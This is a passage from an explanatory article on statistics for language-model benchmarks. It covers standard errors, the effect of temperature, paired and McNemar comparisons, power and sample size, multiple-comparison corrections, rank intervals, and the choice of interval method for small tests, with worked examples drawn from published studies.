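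The tester's choice of clusters depends on the claim the score is meant to support. BIG-Bench Hard has 6,511 items from 23 tasks. If the claim is about those 23 tasks, new items would come from the same tasks, so the tester doesn't need to treat the tasks as a random draw. If the claim is about reasoning tasks in general, each task is a cluster, and the benchmark is closer to a sample of 23 than to a sample of 6,511.

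### Using probabilities instead of sampled answers

For some tests, a tester can remove the chance part without repeats. If a model answers a multiple-choice item directly with one letter, the tester can use the probability the model gives to the correct letter as the score. For example, a probability of 0.7 gives a score of 0.7. This score is exactly x, so e is zero. In the uniform example, the variance falls by two-thirds, as much as with unlimited repeats.

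Harnesses that pick the most probable option and score it 0 or 1 lose this advantage, because they round a probability of 0.7 up to 1. When Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024) came out, the company knew of no open-source harness that used the probability itself as the score.

The method doesn't work for models that reason before answering, because the probability of the final letter depends on the reasoning before it, and another attempt might lead to a different letter. Since many companies also keep token probabilities private, repeated sampling is the only practical option for most tests of current leading models.

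### Does a lower temperature reduce the noise?

Setting the temperature to 0 reduces chance variation by making the model give nearly the same answer every time, but Miller advises against it unless the tester wants to know how the model performs at that temperature.

If a model's chance of being right on a true/false test is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across items at temperature 1, Var(x) is 1/12, as before. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more probable answer, so it is certain to get an item right if its chance was above 0.5 and certain to get it wrong otherwise. This removes the chance part of the variance, but it raises Var(x) from 1/12 to 1/4 because every expected score is now 0 or 1. The total variance of a single answer was already 1/4 at temperature 1, so lowering the temperature does not make the estimate of generalized accuracy more precise. It also means that repeats,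 which could have reduced the variance to 1/12 at temperature 1, no longer help.

The score can change too. If the chances are instead spread evenly from 1/3 to 1, the expected score is 67% at temperature 1. At temperature 0 it is 75%, because three-quarters of the items have a chance above 0.5.

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025), in *Beyond the Singular*, provide data that can test both predictions. They ran four open models on four benchmarks, once at temperature 0 and 50 times at temperature 0.7. For all 16 pairs of model and benchmark, the scores averaged over 50 answers had smaller standard errors than the scores from the single run at temperature 0. For Ministral 8B on MuSR, a test of 756 multi-step reasoning problems, the standard errors imply that the variance of the item averages rose from about 0.06 at temperature 0.7 to about 0.25 at temperature 0. This fourfold rise is even larger than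 the one in Miller's example. For Llama 3.1 70B on GSM8K, where the model got most items right nearly every time, the variance rose by only about half.

Scores also shifted by up to 4.2 points. Temperature 0 gave the higher score in 11 of the 16 cases and tied in one. The other four were all on MuSR, where every model did worse at temperature 0. A tester therefore can't correct for the change by subtracting a fixed amount.

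Wang found a similar trade-off in comparisons between pairs of models on CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code. The total noise was about the same at temperatures 0.2 and 0.8, but most of it came from differences between items at 0.2 and from chance at 0.8.

These results support Miller's advice for generalized accuracy. For benchmark accuracy, temperature 0 removes most of the chance variation, but it gives a precise measurement of the model at temperature 0, which is useful only if people will run the model at that setting.

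### Are the items a random sample?

The standard error for generalized accuracy assumes that a benchmark's questions were drawn at random from all possible questions, which is rarely true. Nobody has a list of all possible medical questions, for example, and benchmark builders usually use whatever questions are available. Of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 27.0% used convenience samples, meaning items that were easy to obtain, and only 17.1% used random sampling or stratified sampling, which draws separately from each part of a subject. They give the example of AIME, which students take without calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's score on it wouldn't predict how the model does on problems with larger numbers.

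Berk and Freedman (2001), in *Statistical Assumptions as Empirical Commitments*, attack this use of statistics in criminology. Researchers who study, say, the women living in one shelter often treat them as a random sample from an undefined larger population. They can describe that population only as one from which the data could be a random sample, which is circular. Berk and Freedman conclude that "inferences to imaginary populations are also imaginary".

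They also doubt the assumption of independence. In one simulation, probation officers were more likely to report a person for a violation if they had just reported the previous person. With 17 reports in 100 cases, the usual formula gave a standard error of 3.8 points, but the correct value was 5.8. Benchmark items can be similarly dependent, for example when one worker writes a series of near copies. Clustering corrects for this only if the tester knows which items belong together.

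One response is to report accuracy on the benchmark without generalizing to a larger population of questions, as Kher and colleagues do. *What's more general than a whole population?*, an article on medical statistics, explains the principle that sampling error shrinks to zero as the sample approaches the whole population. This approach is safe, but it doesn't indicate how the model will do on other questions, which is what most readers want from a benchmark.

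Anthropic defends the imagined population, which it calls a "question universe", as a test of robustness. The original conclusions should generally hold on a new benchmark with the same distribution of difficulty. This is worth knowing, and the standard error can be used to check it. But real new questions may well be harder or easier, and the standard error doesn't measure by how much.

*Two spans of the bridge of inference* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, quotes a broader view from the statisticians Jerome Cornfield and John Tukey. An experiment on one race of fruit fly supports statistical conclusions about that race only. Geneticists often extend the conclusions to the whole species or to other insects, and are often right to do so, but they rely on their knowledge of biology. Similarly, a tester can use statistics to generalize from 198 items to other questions that the same people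 might have written by the same process. Concluding that the model "knows chemistry" also requires an argument about chemistry and about the questions.

An error bar for generalized accuracy seems best read as showing how much the score might change if the builder repeated the same process. The uncertainty about anything broader is usually at least that large. Zhou and colleagues took the most recent public problems from a programming website. They sensibly acknowledge that treating these as a random draw is an idealization, and they report intervals for both targets. Builders could avoid part of this problem by defining a large pool of questions first and then sampling from it.

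### Errors that the formulas can't detect

Miller's formula attributes all variation to items and chance. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) adds other terms, including one for the wording of the prompt and one for wordings that make particular items harder. A tester cannot estimate these two terms by running the same prompt repeatedly, because the wording never changes.

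The formula also does not account for wrong answer keys. If a model always gives the true answer and the key is wrong, x and the chance variance are both 0 for that item, exactly as if the item were too hard. Suppose 5% of the keys on a 200-item test are wrong and a model knows every answer. It scores 95%, with an interval from about 92% to 98%. Contamination has the opposite effect, because a memorized answer raises x to 1, as if the item were easy. The formula does not account for poor construct validity either, because it uses only the scores.

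When a model repeatedly gives the same answer and is marked wrong, that can suggest a bad answer key. Zhang and colleagues picked out 18 GSM8K items on which Llama 3.1 70B was scored correct at most 10% of the time but mostly gave the same answer. When they read the items, they found that eight had a wrong key or an ambiguous question. The other ten were sound and the model had repeated the same mistake, so someone had to read the items to tell the two cases apart.

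## What sampling theory says about comparing models

People mostly use benchmark scores to decide which of two models is better. Miller gives the example of a company choosing between two fictional models, Galleon and Dreadnought, for coding and mathematical work. The table shows their scores, with standard errors in parentheses. HumanEval is a coding test. The standard errors for MGSM account for the clustering of its questions.

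| Benchmark | Items | Galleon | Dreadnought | Galleon's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | 65.5% (0.7) | 63.0% (0.7) | +2.5 points |
| HumanEval | 164 | 83.6% (3.2) | 86.7% (3.0) | −3.1 points |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 75.3% (1.6) | 78.0% (1.5) | −2.7 points |

Dreadnought wins two of the three tests, and by slightly larger margins. Yet the only clear win in the table is Galleon's on MATH.

### Why overlapping intervals don't settle the question

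Two models' 95% confidence intervals can overlap even when the models are unlikely to be equally good. On MATH, the intervals run from 64.1% to 66.9% for Galleon and from 61.6% to 64.4% for Dreadnought. If the models were equally good, chance would have to have raised Galleon's score and lowered Dreadnought's by enough to produce the whole gap, which is less likely than a large error in one score alone.

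If the two errors are independent, their variances add, so the standard error of the difference is

SE(difference) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² )

For MATH, the standard error of the difference is √(0.7² + 0.7²), or about 1.0 point, and the 2.5-point lead is well over 1.96 times that. When two scores have equal standard errors, their 95% intervals overlap until the gap reaches 3.9 times that standard error, but a gap of 2.8 times is enough to rule out a difference of zero at the 95% level. Intervals that don't overlap therefore show a difference by this standard, at least when the tester makes only one comparison.

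This formula is the best a reader can do when two companies publish only their scores and standard errors. It also works if the companies drew different random samples from the same set of questions.

### Paired comparison

When both models answer the same items, a tester can subtract one model's score from the other's on each item and treat the differences as a single set of scores. If dᵢ is the difference on item i and d̄ is the average difference, the standard error is

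SE(paired) = √( Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) / n )

This is usually smaller than the previous formula's result, because the variance of a difference is

Var(s_A − s_B) = Var(s_A) + Var(s_B) − 2Cov(s_A, s_B)

The covariance is positive when the items that are hard for one model tend to be hard for the other. A benchmark with unusually hard items then lowers both scores, and the gap between them changes less than either score does. Dividing by n and writing the covariance in terms of the correlation r gives

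SE(paired) = √( SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B )

The correlation on MATH is 0.50, so the standard error of the difference falls from 1.0 to 0.7 points. Miller gives these results for the three tests:

| Benchmark | Correlation | Galleon's lead | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.50 | +2.5 points | +1.2 to +3.8 |
| HumanEval | 0.64 | −3.1 points | −7.2 to +1.0 |
| MGSM | 0.37 | −2.7 points | −6.1 to +0.7 |

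Only the MATH interval excludes zero. If the listed standard errors and correlation are right, the HumanEval interval should be somewhat wider, about −8.3 to +2.1, but it would still include zero. The MGSM interval includes zero only because the standard errors are corrected for clustering. Without that correction, each model's standard error would be 0.9 points, and Dreadnought's lead would appear statistically significant even with the unpaired formula.

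It is safer to conclude that Galleon is better at MATH and that the other two comparisons are undecided. Miller's suggestion that a careful analyst would tend to prefer Galleon overall goes a little too far, since the data are consistent with Dreadnought being six or seven points better on the other two tests.

Pairing needs no extra data if the tester has the item scores. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared 40 pairs of models on an older version of Hugging Face's leaderboard and found that pairing reduced the number of items needed by a median factor of 2.15. Kotawala attributes the unpaired formula to Miller, but Miller's sample-size formula is paired.

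Pairing reduces the variance by a larger fraction when models answer each item repeatedly. The random variation in one model's score on an item is unrelated to the other's, so only their expected scores are correlated. In Miller's uniform example, where the expected scores have a correlation of 0.5, pairing reduces the variance by a sixth when each model answers once and by half with unlimited answers.

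### McNemar's test

McNemar's test is a paired comparison for items scored 0 or 1. Suppose two models answer the same 100 items. Both are right on 55 and both are wrong on 25. Model A alone is right on 15, and model B alone on 5, so A leads by 70% to 60%.

The test uses only the 20 items on which the models disagree. If the models were equally accurate, each disagreement would be as likely to favour A as B. A fair coin gives a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 about 4% of the time. This 4% is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no true difference. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%. With the unpaired formula, the difference would not have been significant, because the interval runs from −3 to +23 points and so includes zero.

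For larger counts, testers often use an approximation. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) gives it as

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c)

where b and c are the numbers of items that only A and only B got right. A value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level, and the example gives 81/20, or 4.05.

In *DRBENCHER* (2026), a 268-question test of AI agents, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.1% and Gemini Flash 18.4%. McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.24, so their order could easily be due to chance. Claude's lead over GPT-5.2, which scored 10.6%, has a p-value below 0.001.

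The 5% threshold for significance is only a convention. Kotawala reports a 0.46-point gap between two models on 10,042 items, with a p-value of 0.049 from the approximate test and 0.054 from the exact test. The two p-values are practically the same evidence, but only the first counts as significant.

### How many items a comparison needs

A test can also miss a real difference. Power is the probability that it detects a true difference of a given size, and testers usually aim for 80%. The minimum detectable effect is the smallest true difference that the test would detect with that probability. Miller's formula for the number of independent items is

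n = (z_α + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / δ²

Its inputs are:

- δ, the true difference that the tester wants to detect
- z_α, which is 1.96 for a false-positive rate of 5%
- z_β, which is 0.84 for a power of 80%
- ω², the variance between items in the difference between the models' expected scores, or Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B)
- σ_A² and σ_B², the average chance variance of each model's answers
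- K_A and K_B, the number of answers each model gives per item

An observed gap has to reach 1.96 standard errors to be significant. If the true gap is exactly that large, chance pushes the observed gap below the threshold half the time. The true gap has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger for the test to detect it 80% of the time, which is why the two z values are added.

In Miller's first example, the scores have no chance part and ω² is 1/9. Detecting a difference of 3 points then takes 2.8² × (1/9) / 0.03², or about 969 items, and Miller concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The 1/9 is an error, because the uniform example with a correlation of 0.5 gives an ω² of 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 727 items. But even 1,000 items are probably too few for most current tests, where models write out their answers. With the corrected ω², a chance variance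 of 1/6 for each model and one answer per item, the formula gives about 3,600 items.

Miller's second example has 198 items, the same number as GPQA Diamond, and includes this chance variance. Sampling ten answers per item instead of one lowers the minimum detectable effect from 13.2 to 7.5 points by Miller's figures, or from 12.9 to 6.8 points with the corrected ω². Unlimited answers would lower it only to 5.7 points, so detecting a 3-point difference requires more items.

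Real models often disagree less than the ones in this example. If two strong models disagree on only 10% of 198 items and answer each item once, the minimum detectable effect is about 6 points, which is still larger than most gaps between leading models on GPQA Diamond.

Kotawala applied the same reasoning to the top ten models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard. For 4 of the 9 gaps between adjacent models, the benchmark's 12,032 items were too few to detect a true difference of that size with 80% power. The number rose to 6 when Kotawala treated the 14 subjects as clusters. This standard is stricter than the usual significance test because it requires an observed gap of 2.8 standard errors instead of 1.96, so some pairs that fail it may still differ significantly by the usual test.

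### Many comparisons at once

A 5% false-positive rate applies to one test. If a tester makes 20 independent comparisons between equally good models, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. A leaderboard of ten models allows 45 pairwise comparisons. These aren't independent, but testing them all still raises the chance of at least one false positive above 5%.

The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. Holm's method gives the same protection against any false positive and finds at least as many real differences. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each in turn with 5% divided by the number of tests not yet passed. It stops at the first failure. With p-values of 0.001, 0.015, 0.035 and 0.2, the first three thresholds are 0.0125, 0.0167 and 0.025, so the first two results pass and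 the third fails.

The Benjamini–Hochberg method is less strict because it limits the expected share of false positives among the results that pass. The first three results in this example would pass. The method suits a first search through many models, while Holm's method is better when even one false claim would be a serious problem.

In *Medical Specialty Prediction from Bangla Patient Narratives* (2026), a comparison between a Gemini model and a Grok model had a p-value of 0.035, which rose to 0.104 after Holm's correction for four tests.

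In *evalci*, Chandrahas (2026) reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine models from Meta's Llama 3 report. After Holm's correction for all 36 pairs, 3 of the 8 gaps between models ranked next to each other were not significant. These gaps were 0.8 to 1.3 points on about 14,000 questions, and each would have been significant if tested alone. Chandrahas did not have scores for individual questions and had to use an unpaired test, so a paired test might well find some of these gaps significant.

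Testing models one at a time can also hide a pattern they share. ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* checked whether 25 models did worse on rewritten versions of 100 GSM8K problems. Three did significantly worse and one significantly better, when about one false positive would be expected. The post also tested seven models together, one from each family, because related models tend to make similar mistakes, so the 25 results are far from independent. This test gave a p-value of 0.047 for a general decline, but a different choice of seven gave 0.078, so the evidence is weak.

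### Picking the best

The highest of several scores is usually too high, because the top-scoring model tends to have benefited from luck as well as ability. If ten variants of a model are equally good and their errors are independent, the best score will on average be about 1.5 standard errors above their true accuracy. For variants with a true accuracy of 80% on 198 items, that is 4.4 points, which gives an expected best score of about 84%.

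The excess grows slowly with the number of variants, from 0.6 standard errors for two variants to 2.5 for a hundred. It is smaller when the variants are scored on the same test, because their errors are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the expected excess for ten variants falls to 3.1 points.

Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026) estimated this excess on SWE-bench Verified, with 173 entries and 500 tasks. They repeatedly drew a random set of tasks from the benchmark, ranked the models on those tasks, and measured how far the winner's score exceeded its score on the full benchmark. After scaling the result to 500 tasks, they estimated that the two tied leaders' score of 79.2% was 0.9 points too high. The top score rose 13 times in 2025, and 7 of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

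The correction seems to work reasonably well. Xu and colleagues split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half many times, chose the winner on one half and scored it again on the other. The correction reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 points. A developer can avoid the problem altogether by choosing a variant on one set of items and reporting its score on another. If a company tests many versions privately and publishes only the best score, that score keeps the full upward bias from luck.

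### How certain a rank is

A model's rank depends on every other model's score as well as its own. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) builds a confidence interval for the rank from paired tests with Holm's correction. If 3 of 15 models are significantly better than a given model and 5 are significantly worse, the interval for its rank is 4 to 10.

One study used results for 15 models on MMLU, with 100 questions from each of 57 subjects and 100 wordings of the prompt. When every response was treated as independent, each model had a single rank. When the subjects were treated as the sample, several intervals overlapped, and three models could have ranked fourth. The second analysis better indicates how the models would rank on new subjects, because the first treats related responses as independent, as pooling repeated answers does.

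Many programs instead estimate rank intervals by bootstrapping, repeatedly redrawing items at random and re-ranking the models. This can fail when models are equally good. In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), also by Neuhof and Benjamini, ordinary bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks 66% of the time when there were ties, compared with 98% for intervals built from paired tests. Xu and colleagues reduce this problem by drawing fewer tasks than the benchmark contains. On SWE-bench Verified, their 80% intervals ranged from first to sixth for both leaders, and 13 models were in the top group.

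Checking a leaderboard repeatedly while results come in creates another kind of multiple comparison. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models and computed standard rank intervals 200 times as the results arrived. The intervals were meant to be wrong at most 5% of the time, but at least one was wrong in 30% to 51% of the simulations, depending on the test. The rate was below 4% with a single check planned in advance. Testers who want to stop early need a method designed for repeated checks, such as the one Khosravi and Huo propose, which was wrong in 1.6% of the simulations.

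### Ranking models with very small subsets

Running a full benchmark can be expensive, so some developers use a small part of it. In October 2025, Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta tested how well such subsets rank models (*How Reliable Is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*). For MMLU-Pro, they had item results for 447 models from a public leaderboard. In each of up to 100 trials, they used 300 of these models to select a subset and 50 others to test it.

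For every pair of test models, they checked whether the subset ranked the two in the same order as the full set of items. They grouped the pairs by their gap on the full set, in half-point steps, and found the smallest gap at which the orders agreed at least 80% of the time. The table gives this gap for three ways of choosing MMLU-Pro items. The 95% confidence intervals extend 0.6 to 1.2 points on either side of these figures. Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks use earlier models' results to pick items that represent the rest.

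| Method | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 6.6 points | 4.4 points |
| Anchor Points | 4.1 points | 3.7 points |
| tinyBenchmarks | 5.2 points | 3.7 points |

Selecting items carefully helps most when there are very few of them. With around 250 items, random selection did about as well as the other methods, and all of them could reliably rank models 2 points apart. With 25 items, no method could reliably rank models within 5 points of each other, and 51% of the pairs among 32 models of similar size were that close.

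These figures look better than Miller's because the standard is much easier to meet. A subset passes if it ranks the better model first 80% of the time, even if the difference isn't significant. That requires a true gap of only about 0.84 standard errors, compared with 2.8 for a significance test with 80% power. With 100 random items, the significance test would require a gap of roughly 15 points. A subset of 100 items can therefore be good enough for choosing which of many early versions to develop further, but too small to support a published claim that one model beats another by 4 points.

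## Simulations and fitted models: which intervals to use

The standard error formulas work well on benchmarks with many items, but they don't show how many items are enough, which a simulation can. The researcher sets a true accuracy, simulates thousands of test results from it and computes an interval from each. The share of intervals that contain the true accuracy is the method's coverage, which should be about 95% for a 95% interval. Researchers can't measure coverage this way on real models because they don't know the models' true accuracy.

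Suppose the true accuracy is 95% and the test has 30 items. In about 21% of the simulated tests (0.95³⁰), the model gets every item right. The usual formula then gives a standard error of zero, so the interval runs from 100% to 100% and misses the true value. It also misses in the rare tests with 24 or fewer correct answers. Only about 78% of these "95%" intervals contain the true accuracy.

### Intervals for a single score

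Statisticians call the usual interval the normal interval because it assumes that average scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). This is nearly true for large samples, by the central limit theorem (CLT).

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested how well the normal approximation works for small benchmarks. They drew 100 true accuracies at random between 0 and 100%, and for each one simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes: 3, 10, 30 and 100 items. Even with 100 items, the 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time.

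Bootstrap intervals also fell short. To compute one, a program draws items at random from the original set, allowing repeats, to make thousands of new sets, each the same size as the original. The interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the new sets' average scores. If a model got all 30 items right, as GPT-5.2 did on the 2025 AIME problems, every new set also scores 100%, so the bootstrap interval has no width either.

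Two other methods did well. The first is the Wilson interval, from 1927. The normal interval uses the standard error at the observed score. Wilson's method instead goes through every possible true accuracy *p* and keeps those for which the observed score s̄ lies within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that *p* itself implies:

|s̄ − p| ≤ z√( p(1 − p)/n ), with z = 1.96

Solving this for *p* gives the two ends of the interval:

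( s̄ + z²/2n ± z√( s̄(1 − s̄)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

For a perfect score, the upper end is 100% and the lower end simplifies to n/(n + z²). With 30 items that is 30/33.84, or 88.6%. A model with a true accuracy of 88.6% would have a standard error of 5.8 points on 30 items, so a perfect score would be exactly 1.96 standard errors above its true accuracy.

The second method is Bayesian. It starts with a prior, a probability distribution for the accuracy before the test. The simplest prior treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely. With that prior, the updated distribution (the posterior) after S right and F wrong answers is Beta(S + 1, F + 1). The interval covers the middle 95% of the posterior and is called a credible interval. If the prior is reasonable, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying inside it. Many people mistakenly interpret an ordinary confidence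 interval this way.

Bowyer and colleagues also tried the Clopper–Pearson interval, which uses exact binomial probabilities. Its coverage never drops below 95%, but it is usually wider than necessary. The table shows all five methods applied to two results on a 30-item test.

| Method | 24 of 30 right | 30 of 30 right |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 65.7% to 94.3% | 100% to 100% |
| Bootstrap | 63.3% to 93.3% | 100% to 100% |
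| Wilson | 62.7% to 90.5% | 88.6% to 100% |
| Clopper–Pearson | 61.4% to 92.3% | 88.4% to 100% |
| Beta posterior | 62.5% to 90.4% | 88.8% to 99.9% |

The simulation gave the Bayesian method a slight advantage, because it drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the method used as its prior. This guarantees that the Bayesian intervals have the right coverage on average. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated the test with true accuracies clustered in the middle of the range or near one end. The Bayesian intervals were then too wide on very small tests, but this problem shrank quickly as the number of items grew, and their coverage generally stayed at least as good as the normal interval's.

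The choice of interval matters little on larger tests. For a score of 90% on GPQA Diamond, Wilson's interval runs from about 85% to 93%, only a percentage point lower than the normal interval. But Wilson's is just as easy to compute and is included in standard software, so there is little reason to use the normal interval for a score that averages independent ones and zeros.

### Small tests with related items

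Miller's correction for clustered items is also unreliable on small tests. Bowyer and colleagues simulated items in groups of five, from 10 items in 2 groups to 300 items in 60 groups. Each group's accuracy varied around the model's overall accuracy. On the smaller tests, the clustered formula's intervals had too little coverage, probably because the formula uses only a few groups to estimate how much groups differ. Of the methods they tested, only a Bayesian one that accounted for the groups had the right coverage at every size.

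That method again used the same assumptions as the program that generated the data. The simulated items were also strongly correlated within groups: at the average setting, two items in the same group had a correlation of 0.5. Miller's ratios of clustered to ordinary standard errors imply a correlation of roughly 0.5 for DROP but only about 0.1 for RACE-H, so the simulation is a better guide to tests like DROP.

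### Recommendations for fewer than 100 items

In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) ran a broader set of simulations to choose the default methods for evalstats, a free program for analysing small AI tests. For items scored 0 or 1, the simulations used 12 true accuracies from 2% to 98%. Arawjo also drew small samples from large sets of real benchmark results and treated the average of each large set as the true score. The table shows how often the 95% intervals contained the true score.

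| Method | Data | 15 items | 30 items | 50 items | 100 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Simulated | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| Bootstrap | Simulated | 69% | 80% | 88% | 91% |
| Wilson | Simulated | 96% | 96% | 95% | 95% |
| Normal | Real | 85% | 91% | 93% | 95% |
| Bootstrap | Real | 86% | 91% | 94% | 95% |
| Wilson | Real | 96% | 96% | 96% | 96% |

An average can hide bad cases, so Arawjo also reports the worst combination of true accuracy and test size. The bootstrap's coverage there was 17%, and Wilson's was 91%. The recommendations for tests of 15 to 100 items are:

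| Type of score | One model | Difference between two models on the same items |
|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Wilson | Bonett–Price |
| Any value from 0 to 1 | t-interval on the log-odds scale | t-interval on the log-odds scale |
| Ratings from 1 to 5 | t-interval on the log-odds scale | Bayesian interval |

A t-interval is slightly wider than the normal interval, to allow for estimating the spread from few items. The log-odds of a score *p*, ln(p/(1 − p)), can take any value, so an interval calculated in log-odds always stays between 0% and 100% when converted back to percentages. With fewer than 15 items, evalstats reports no statistics.

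The Bonett–Price interval corrects the paired formula by adding one imaginary item that only model A gets right and one that only model B gets right. If two models get the same results on all 30 items of a test, the ordinary paired formula gives a difference of zero with a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the models are certain to be equal. With the two imaginary items, the interval runs from −8.7 to +8.7 points. In the earlier McNemar example, where A alone was right on 15 of 100 items and B alone on 5, the correction barely changes the interval, from 1.5 to 18.5 points without it to 1.0 to 18.6 with it.

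Bowyer and colleagues recommended a Bayesian method for paired comparisons of right-or-wrong scores. It also gives the probability that model A is better than model B, which a p-value does not. Arawjo found that the method gets worse beyond about 125 items, even though more data should help. The likely cause is how the program does the calculation. It draws 10,000 guesses at the two accuracies and their correlation from the prior, then weights each guess by how well it fits the results. With more items, fewer guesses fit, so the interval depends on only a handful of them. If that is the reason, more guesses or a better way of choosing them would fix the problem, and the Bayesian approach is sound.

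### Why people disagree about the bootstrap

Arawjo strongly advises against using bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 items. Miller considers the bootstrap unnecessary for ordinary averages because the normal formula is simpler and works on large benchmarks. He accepts it for complicated scores or sampling schemes. The job-search company Indeed recommends the bootstrap as a general method. In its simulation, bootstrap intervals from one answer per item had coverage of 95% to 96% on tests of 100 to 400 items.

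Much of the disagreement comes from the true accuracies in the simulations. Indeed used only one, 70%. Of Arawjo's 12, seven were at most 10% or at least 90%, where small tests often produce perfect or zero scores. For right-or-wrong items the coverage follows from binomial probabilities, so anyone can check how much this matters without a simulation:

| True accuracy | Items | Normal interval | Wilson interval |
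|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 30 | 95% | 93% |
| 70% | 100 | 95% | 94% |
| 95% | 30 | 78% | 94% |
| 95% | 100 | 88% | 97% |

The normal interval does slightly better than Wilson's when accuracy is 70%, even with 30 items, but it does badly when accuracy is 95%, even with 100. The bootstrap follows the normal interval closely in both Arawjo's and Indeed's results, so it should behave similarly here. Leading models often score above 90% on small tests such as AIME, and Arawjo's warning applies to those scores.

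The warning is too broad for middling scores, though. On the real data, the ordinary bootstrap reached 95% coverage for paired right-or-wrong results. Arawjo writes that no bootstrap method did so even with 100 items, but that was true only of the simulated data, which included very lopsided comparisons.

The bootstrap is most useful for scores that aren't simple averages, but studies disagree about how well it works for them. Bowyer and colleagues found that its intervals had too little coverage for F1, a harmonic mean like SimpleQA's F-score, on tests of up to 100 items, while a Bayesian interval did well. *Indeed* reports that the bootstrap had 94% to 95% coverage for Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, on 100 or more items. A normal formula derived for kappa did equally well, so the central limit theorem can still help with such scores if someone derives the right formula.

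When a model answers each item several times, Indeed advises resampling whole items and keeping all the answers to each one. With 200 items and five answers each, intervals made this way had 95.2% coverage, and those from the normal formula applied to the item averages had 94.7%. Resampling the answers within each item as well counted the chance variation twice and made the intervals too wide.

Indeed also tried taking a majority vote of three answers per item, and coverage fell to 7%. The intervals were centred on the accuracy of the vote, but Indeed checked them against the accuracy of a single answer, which is lower. For example, if there are only two possible answers and each attempt is right 70% of the time, a vote of three is right 78% of the time.

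### What a simulation takes for granted

A simulation shows how a method performs on the data the researcher chose to generate. Changing only the mix of true accuracies can change which method looks best, as happened with the bootstrap. None of these simulations included wrong answer keys or a benchmark that leaves out part of its subject. Intervals from a method with perfect coverage in simulation can therefore still miss a real model's true ability most of the time.

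Arawjo samples from real results instead of inventing a distribution of scores, but this tests only whether a small sample predicts the score on the larger benchmark it came from, not whether that benchmark predicts anything else. Still, a method that fails under the simple conditions of a simulation is unlikely to do better under more complicated ones, so simulations are most useful for ruling methods out.

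### Estimating ability and difficulty together

All the intervals so far start from a model's average score. Another approach is to fit a statistical model to the result of every item, which can separate how able a language model is from how hard the items are. The simplest version is the Rasch model, which the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch developed for school tests. It gives each test-taker an ability *a* and each item a difficulty *d*, and sets the chance of a right answer to

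P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − d))

The log-odds of a right answer are a − d, the model's ability minus the item's difficulty. A model with an ability of 1 therefore has a 73% chance of answering an item of difficulty 0 correctly, a 50% chance at difficulty 1 and a 12% chance at difficulty 3.

This allows comparisons between models that took different tests. Suppose model A scores 80% on an easy set of items, model B scores 60% on a hard set, and model C takes both and scores 85% and 50%. If the items within each set are treated as equally difficult, A is 0.35 below C in log-odds and B is 0.41 above C. B is therefore the most able, even though it scored lower than A, and the Rasch model predicts that A would get about 41% on the hard set. *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) uses the same idea to compare language models through their published scores on several benchmarks.

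The prediction for A relies on the assumption that each item is equally hard for every model. If A is especially strong in the subject of the hard set, it could score much higher than 41%.

In the Rasch model, a basic form of item response theory, every item separates strong from weak test-takers equally well. A common extension, the two-parameter model, gives each item its own slope, so the chance of a right answer rises steeply with ability on some items and slowly on others. *HoF-Bench* (2026), a test of how well AI systems find known security flaws in software, fitted both models and found no clear improvement from the extra slopes.

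### Mixed models and NIST's results

A mixed model has the same basic form as a Rasch model but can include other influences on the result. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026) used one to compare language models that answered yes-or-no questions about 200 research papers:

log-odds = baseline + model effect + question effect + paper effect

The model and question effects are "fixed", meaning the software estimates each one separately. The paper effect is "random", meaning the software treats the 200 papers' effects as draws from a normal distribution and estimates how widely they vary. This accounts for clustering, because all the answers about one paper share its effect. Four of the language models did not differ significantly from the baseline, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

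In a February 2026 report, NIST tested 22 leading language models on GPQA Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite, a multilingual version of MMLU, and compared three ways of computing an interval. The first used the simple standard error of the overall average. The second averaged the scores of repeated answers to each item and used the formula for the chosen target, either benchmark or generalized accuracy. The third used a mixed model, which NIST applied only to generalized accuracy.

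| Target | Widest intervals | Middle | Narrowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy | Simple formula | – | Item averages |
| Generalized accuracy | Simple formula | Item averages | Mixed model |

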